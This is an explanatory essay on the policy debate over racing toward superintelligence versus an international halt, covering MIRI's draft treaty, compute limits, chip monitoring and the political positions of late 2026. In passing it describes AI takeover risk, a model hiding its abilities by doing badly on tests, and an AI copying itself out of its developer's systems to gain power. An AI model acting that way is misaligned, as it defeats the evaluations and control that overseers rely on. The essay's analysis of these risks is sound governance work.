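Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to give its owners "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, from the same year, calls on democracies to band together and gain "robust military superiority" through AI. If China will not stop, an American pause could leave the world's most powerful technology with an authoritarian government. A country that is well ahead, unlike one that is level with its rival, can also use part of its lead to work on safety and still finish first.

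The illustration supports the worry about a rival that will not stop, and some people who want a global halt share that worry. In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) criticises the idea that a company should stop on its own and raise awareness whatever its competitors do. He would prefer a global pause lasting decades. If that fails, he wants the leading safety-minded companies to agree to pause together and "burn the lead", using their head start for alignment research with help from AIs just short of superintelligence. They would release their own superintelligence just before a less careful company could beat them to it. He calls this plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one.

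How much safety work this allows depends on the length of the lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China made a deal that nobody enforced elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander put the American lead at one to two years by converting a tenfold advantage in computing power into time. The six-month figure is instead an estimate of how soon a Chinese company could match the American models.

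MIRI uses the six-month gap as an argument against pausing alone, and it is a good one. It is an equally good argument against counting on a lead, because the country in front would have only those six months to work on safety. Aaron Scher of MIRI made this point in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, saying that racing ahead of China gains only a couple of months. A few months might be enough if alignment needs only one more round of tests, but even Alexander's two years would be far too short if it needs a new science.

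The time available for safety work might matter a lot. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% with strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work, and at 75% with almost no effort. If a takeover counts as losing control, *p* falls from 0.93 to 0.25, a much bigger drop than the 43% that would make abstaining worthwhile. But a country that abstains alone does not give its rival ten years of careful work. Only an agreement could do that, so these figures also support a joint halt.

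Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replied to Alexander that a company pausing alone could stop improving its models, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume training if nobody followed. This would risk only part of its lead and could show competitors that it was serious. Irving also thinks a company may find it easier to pause on its own terms than to promise a pause that depends on what others do, because keeping that promise would require acting on ambiguous evidence about them.

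### Why a government unsure about extinction might still not race

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against racing without taking a position on how likely loss of control is. It starts from two assumptions made by advocates of racing: that the first country with superintelligence could overpower every other military, and that governments know this. If so, China or Russia would have reason to attack American data centres or chip factories before the United States finished building superintelligence. A lead that decisive also requires AI to improve extremely fast, because otherwise rivals could keep up, and fast improvement leaves little time to work out how to control it.

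Even a superintelligence that obeyed its owners would endanger democracy. The few people in charge of it would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their country, which would make a coup much easier. This is a different answer to the argument about good guys, because it applies even if alignment works. Nobody would be able to restrain the good guys if they stopped being good.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would hold back if it were sure the other would. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by cheating whatever the other does. In the illustration, the countries face a trust dilemma only when *p* is below 0.6. At *p* = 0.8, both prefer a mutual halt to a mutual race, but each can still gain by cheating, so their shared preference is not enough to secure a halt.

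However, Katzke and Futerman also assume that states want to survive and do not seek to dominate others. Such a country would value its own victory no more than the safety of a halt, so both score 60. It would consider a rival's total victory as bad as extinction, which scores 0. Breaking a halt then yields 60*p*, which is less than 60 unless control is certain. At *p* = 0.2, a mutual halt scores 60, racing alone 12, racing together 6 and abstaining alone 0. These scores are in the same proportions as those in their own example (10, 2, 1 and 0).

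Their conclusion therefore depends on what governments want. A government that wants only security has no reason to cheat on a halt it trusts other countries to keep, even if it thinks it could probably control a superintelligence. Amodei's call for military superiority suggests that some people want more than security.

Without a halt, a government that wants only to survive may still race. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States is 90% confident it can control its superintelligence, and believes there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. Building it carries a 10% risk of disaster and abstaining carries a 20% risk, so the United States builds it. An agreement that brought the chance of a Chinese project below 10% would reverse that choice, even if inspectors could not completely rule out cheating.

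### Four ways governments could respond

Barnett and Scher compare four possible futures. In Off Switch and Halt, countries build the means to stop dangerous AI and eventually use them. In the US National Project, the American government races for global dominance. In Light-Touch, governments leave most decisions to AI companies, much as they did when the paper came out. In Threat of Sabotage, countries hold back because their rivals threaten to wreck any project that gets too far ahead. Barnett and Scher rate the risks of each as follows, where lock-in means that harmful values or a global dictatorship become permanent.

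| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, based on general descriptions of the scenarios. The halt rates so well partly because they assume it works. They list "difficult to implement" among its drawbacks, but the four risk columns leave out the chance that countries would try to agree on a halt and fail. A fair comparison with the national project would have to include that chance.

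The national project has some advantages. The government could impose the same safeguards on all American developers and keep dangerous models away from terrorists. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, also supported the idea in 2024, when it recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence.

To succeed, the project would have to stay ahead of China, keep its technology from spreading, and avoid a war. It would need enough chips, and its methods would have to keep working all the way to superintelligence. The system would have to be aligned. The government would then have to turn it into power over other countries, possibly including a way to defeat their nuclear forces, without letting anyone use it to seize power at home. Barnett and Scher say failing at any of these would defeat the project, and many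 of the failures would be catastrophic. The illustration favors racing in this respect, because *p* covers only loss of control and the score of 100 assumes that everything else goes well.

Even knowing who was ahead would be difficult. A developer might have its model do badly on tests to hide what the model can do, or the model might do so on its own.

Barnett and Scher do suggest ways to make the project less dangerous. It could aim for a particular strategic capability that doesn't require superintelligence, or use AI workers to gain an economic advantage without making the AI smarter. This resembles MIRI's hope in 2017 that someone would build a limited system and use it to buy time. A project that had centralised all American AI development could also stop more easily if its leaders realised they were in danger. But they would have to notice in time, which Barnett and Scher think a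 race makes harder.

Threat of Sabotage is similar to what Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). If one country seemed close to a decisive lead, its rivals could launch cyberattacks on its AI projects, tamper with its models or, in extreme cases, destroy its data centres. The threat might keep everyone's AI below a dangerous level even if governments did not trust one another or believe that superintelligence would kill everyone, because they would only need to fear a rival's power.

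For this to work, countries must be able to see what their rivals are doing and stop them before they gain a decisive advantage. That may be possible while training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but it could become much harder if developers learned to train one with fewer. Security would also have to be good enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models but poor enough to let foreign governments spy on the projects and damage them. Katzke and Futerman describe a related problem for a country trying to win. If its rivals can steal its work, they can keep up, and if they cannot, they have more reason to attack.

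Deterrence is also less effective against loss of control than against military dominance. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of the paper warns that countries might stop racing for strategic advantage but keep building advanced AI for economic reasons, and that some of those systems could be capable enough to escape control. Governments could reduce this danger by agreeing on which systems to prohibit and letting others monitor their projects. Barnett and Scher expect that an arrangement reliable enough to work might need so much cooperation that it would resemble an Off Switch.

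## The worldwide halt they propose and whether it could hold

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Yudkowsky did not sign it because he thought it asked for too little. In TIME he wrote that researchers had needed more than 60 years to reach the AI of 2023, and that making superhuman AI safe could easily take at least half that long.

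Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide stop to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Governments would shut down the big clusters of GPUs, the chips that train AI, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as training methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

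Critics called this nuclear brinkmanship. If China ordered the United States to dismantle OpenAI within six months or see Silicon Valley's data centres bombed, the United States would almost certainly refuse, suspecting a bluff and fearing more ultimatums. China would then have to back down or start a war. Critics also thought that a world frightened enough to risk nuclear war would have better options, such as cutting off chip supplies or spending vastly more on alignment research.

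Yudkowsky replied within two days that he had not proposed using nuclear weapons first. He meant that countries should destroy a dangerous data centre even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation, and should announce this well in advance so that nobody misjudged what they would do. He argued that all law ultimately rests on force and that honest advocates admit this. He conceded that striking a country that had not signed the treaty would be extraordinary, since most treaties bind only their signatories, but he cited Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. He did not expect anyone to adopt his plan.

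The reply corrects a misreading, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so Osirak is a weak precedent for the hardest case, a country that has them. A threat against a nuclear power works only if its leaders believe it, and leaders who see no danger in AI may not believe that anyone would risk a nuclear war over AI. The plan is far more plausible if the United States and China both enforce it than if either is its target, and MIRI's later proposals start with both countries enforcing it.

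### Building the means to stop

Barnett and Scher accept that most of the world does not yet want a halt. They mainly ask governments to keep one possible by building the Off Switch before anyone needs it. Governments would have to know where the AI chips are and what they are used for, and someone would need the legal authority to shut them down. The switch could have several settings, for different lengths of halt or different AI activities, and a first version might cover only the United States. Governments that doubt the argument about superintelligence might still want the switch to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.

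A halt could have three stages:

- **Acute risk mitigation** deals with an emergency, such as an AI that has copied itself out of its developer's computers and is trying to gain power. Governments that act early enough can skip this stage.
- **A short-term pause** lasts months to years, while governments negotiate and develop better ways to check on each other. The United States could begin alone if its lead were long enough. Otherwise China would have to stop at the same time.
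- **A long-term moratorium** lasts years or decades, until researchers have good grounds for thinking that development can safely resume.

An emergency might persuade governments to act, if people survived it. But Barnett and Scher note that evidence of danger that convinces some people does not convince others.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates how ready the necessary tools are. Governments could already track chip shipments, inspect data centres and verify that a chip factory has shut down. But nobody has working prototypes of the more advanced tools, such as chips that securely report their own location or block forbidden uses. Barnett and colleagues concede that most of the plans they examined rely on some tools at this early stage. One of their own plans avoids many of the difficulties by halting the production of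 new AI chips, and rivals can verify that halt with satellite images and electricity readings.

### The draft agreement

In November 2025 Scher and colleagues published the full text of a possible treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. At first they would be the only members of its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. A technical body would coordinate inspections and adjust the treaty's limits.

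The main limits are on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model.

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approved methods only, with monitoring and written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
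| Over 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the ban would begin below the scale of models already in use. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what an AI can do than how much computation goes into it, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They set the limit low because nobody knows what scale is dangerous. People could keep using existing models, many of which anyone can download.

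Countries would have 120 days to put every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared sites. The H100 is an AI chip from the American company Nvidia, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would keep their chips, but inspectors would check what the chips were doing, partly with cameras and power measurements, and owners would have to switch off any chips that couldn't be checked. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory, which is easier because a few companies dominate the supply. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them.

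The treaty would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, improves AI chips, or helps people train large models outside monitored sites. Members would interview researchers and offer asylum to whistleblowers. A country that broke the rules could face sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or air strikes on its data centres. Any country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment.

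The inspection rules have a serious gap because the United States or China could veto a search on its own soil. Inspectors can demand entry to a suspected secret site only if the Executive Council agrees unanimously. Each country would still have its own intelligence services and all of the technical body's data, but if it found evidence that the other was cheating, the treaty would give it no way to force a search. The treaty would allow a member with credible evidence to use force and have the Council review the action afterwards. Between two nuclear powers, that creates the same danger of brinkmanship that critics saw in Yudkowsky's article.

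### What sixteen chips can do

Scher and colleagues chose the limit of sixteen chips so that nobody could do much forbidden training on hardware that escapes inspection. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Assuming they average 40% of their top speed, sixteen H100s would perform about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. They would take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴.

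Scher and colleagues make a more cautious calculation. They assume that the chips run at 50% of top speed and that less precise arithmetic makes them twice as fast, and get about 7 days and two years. A patient group could therefore break the ban with chips it may lawfully keep outside monitored sites, though after two years it would have used only a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.

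These times hold only if training methods do not improve. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year, and Scher and colleagues use that estimate. If research continued at that pace, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP at the start of a halt would need 10²⁴ ÷ 3ⁿ after *n* years.

| Years of further research | Compute needed (FLOP) | Days on 16 H100s at 40% of top speed |
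|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 1,800 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 600 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 200 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 67 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 22 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 7 |

After a little over four years, anyone could train such a model without approval. The technical body could lower the thresholds, as Yudkowsky suggested in 2023, but inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters. Eventually they would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and consider it morally undesirable.

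The threefold rate is an average, and progress sometimes jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold. Progress may also be faster now. Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of using models to reach a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the cost of training fell at the same rate, the four years would shrink to less than two. A halt might slow this progress, since researchers need chips to test new methods. Barnett and Scher list the size of that effect as an open question.

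### Hidden data centres

A data centre with hundreds of thousands of AI chips uses about as much electricity as a small city. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. They estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

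On their assumptions, a hidden site with 1,000 H100s would reach the banned level of 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days. But a model trained with that much compute is nowhere near a superintelligence. The same site would need about four months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, which is less than GPT-4 took, and over three years to reach 10²⁶. Small hidden sites are therefore a modest danger at the start of a halt and a much greater one once training takes less compute. A government hiding a larger project would also have to keep its builders, technicians and suppliers quiet.

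### Stopping research

The halt therefore depends heavily on the research ban, although Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They think governments could enforce the ban because few people have the necessary skills. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But they concede that a different approach to AI might need only a handful of people and ordinary computers, and so would be hard to detect.

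AI systems that do research make enforcement even harder. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought existing models were probably not capable enough to help much in building superintelligence, so inspectors could focus on new training and let old models run. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

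Interviews with 5,000 people will not reveal research that AI agents do inside a data centre, so inspectors would have to watch what existing models were working on. Scher and colleagues expected this to require more invasive controls. They believed their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025, but warned that further progress could weaken it. By late 2026 it had, and a new version would need much stronger rules on how people use existing models.

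### Surveillance and power

Governments could abuse the power to track researchers and inspect computers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this but think a race is more dangerous, because an aligned superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of the world's most powerful technology. They suggest limiting abuse by defining the inspectors' powers narrowly, sharing control between countries and making the process transparent.

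The comparison with a race is aimed at people who expect alignment to work, since MIRI does not think those one to ten people would control anything. The comparison also doesn't address the power the treaty would give to Washington and Beijing. While they were the only members of the Executive Council, they could amend the treaty without anyone else's consent, and countries that refused to join would find it very hard to buy AI chips. Scher and colleagues leave room for other powerful countries on the Council, but each new member would also gain a veto over inspections.

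### What the world would give up

Developers could still build specialised AI for tasks such as drug discovery and climate modelling, but the world would lose the benefits of more capable general-purpose AI. Scher and colleagues also admit that the agreement would give up America's lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing sensitive information to inspectors.

*AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that a pause could harm alignment research too, because researchers learn from working with more capable models. Scher and colleagues say a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They suggest lifting the restrictions only once alignment researchers have spent years successfully solving problems and agree on which methods work. Researchers could do some of this with existing models,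 but if the methods have to work on much more capable systems, a long ban on building them could make agreement hard to reach.

In comments on *A Reply to MacAskill on “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, MacAskill would accept slowing AI as one good strategy among many. He wants to combine it with many technical and political measures that each help a little. This makes sense given his estimates of the risk, but if MIRI is right about the odds, such measures would not be enough.

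### Countries that doubt the danger

A government that expects to control its AI can still gain by breaking a halt, as in the earlier payoff example. The draft offers such governments access to chips if they join and threatens sanctions or force if they try to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues note that similar pressure did not stop North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired them without ever joining. The world has survived those failures, but on MIRI's view a single failure to stop superintelligence would kill everyone. The chip supply does make a halt easier to enforce, since a country would struggle to replace TSMC and ASML in secret.

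In the comments on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, one person complains that the essay assumes without argument that international arms control is impossible. Another replies that the leaders of the United States, Israel, China and Russia all describe AI as a technology they must have.

MIRI concedes that the political will for its agreement does not exist. In its 2026 summary of the draft, it replies that this is often true of a policy "right up until it suddenly isn't". It thinks a near disaster, public pressure or better-informed leaders could change that quickly. The United States and China could begin by promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. They could then set up secure communication channels, warn each other of upcoming major training runs and test inspection methods together. After that, they could agree on binding limits.

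### Where governments and companies stood in late 2026

Donald Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November 2026 that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, 2026). Earlier that month he had been more open to limits, saying he did not mind "guardrails" as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, 2026). That condition leaves some room for an agreement that binds both countries, but very little for the United States to pause alone.

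In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in Congress. The bill, described in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, 2026), would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. It had not become law by early December. It resembles the short-term pause in Barnett and Scher's scheme, with the United States going first, but a halt would still need China to join. Even the *Qiushi* article that warned about AI in China had not called for slowing down.

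In July, over 1,100 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter urging the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic endorsed the letter and that Amodei and several of the company's other co-founders signed it.

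Amodei published a more detailed plan in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause and has argued before that stopping is impossible because America's rivals would continue.

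Several of these measures would help build an Off Switch, especially the power to block training. But Amodei would let development continue by default, whereas MIRI would stop it until researchers know how to proceed safely. If alignment needs decades of work, 60 to 90 days between models will not be enough. Scher and colleagues also argue against waiting for a warning sign, since nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous.

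The campaign group ControlAI, which also wants global restrictions, had criticised an earlier essay by Amodei. Amadori argued in *Alex Amadori's Shortform* that governments need to restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide, not just its release. The November plan partly addresses his objection by letting the government block training, but American legislation would not stop training in other countries. Even this plan met resistance in Washington. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Trump's adviser David Sacks called it "regulatory capture".
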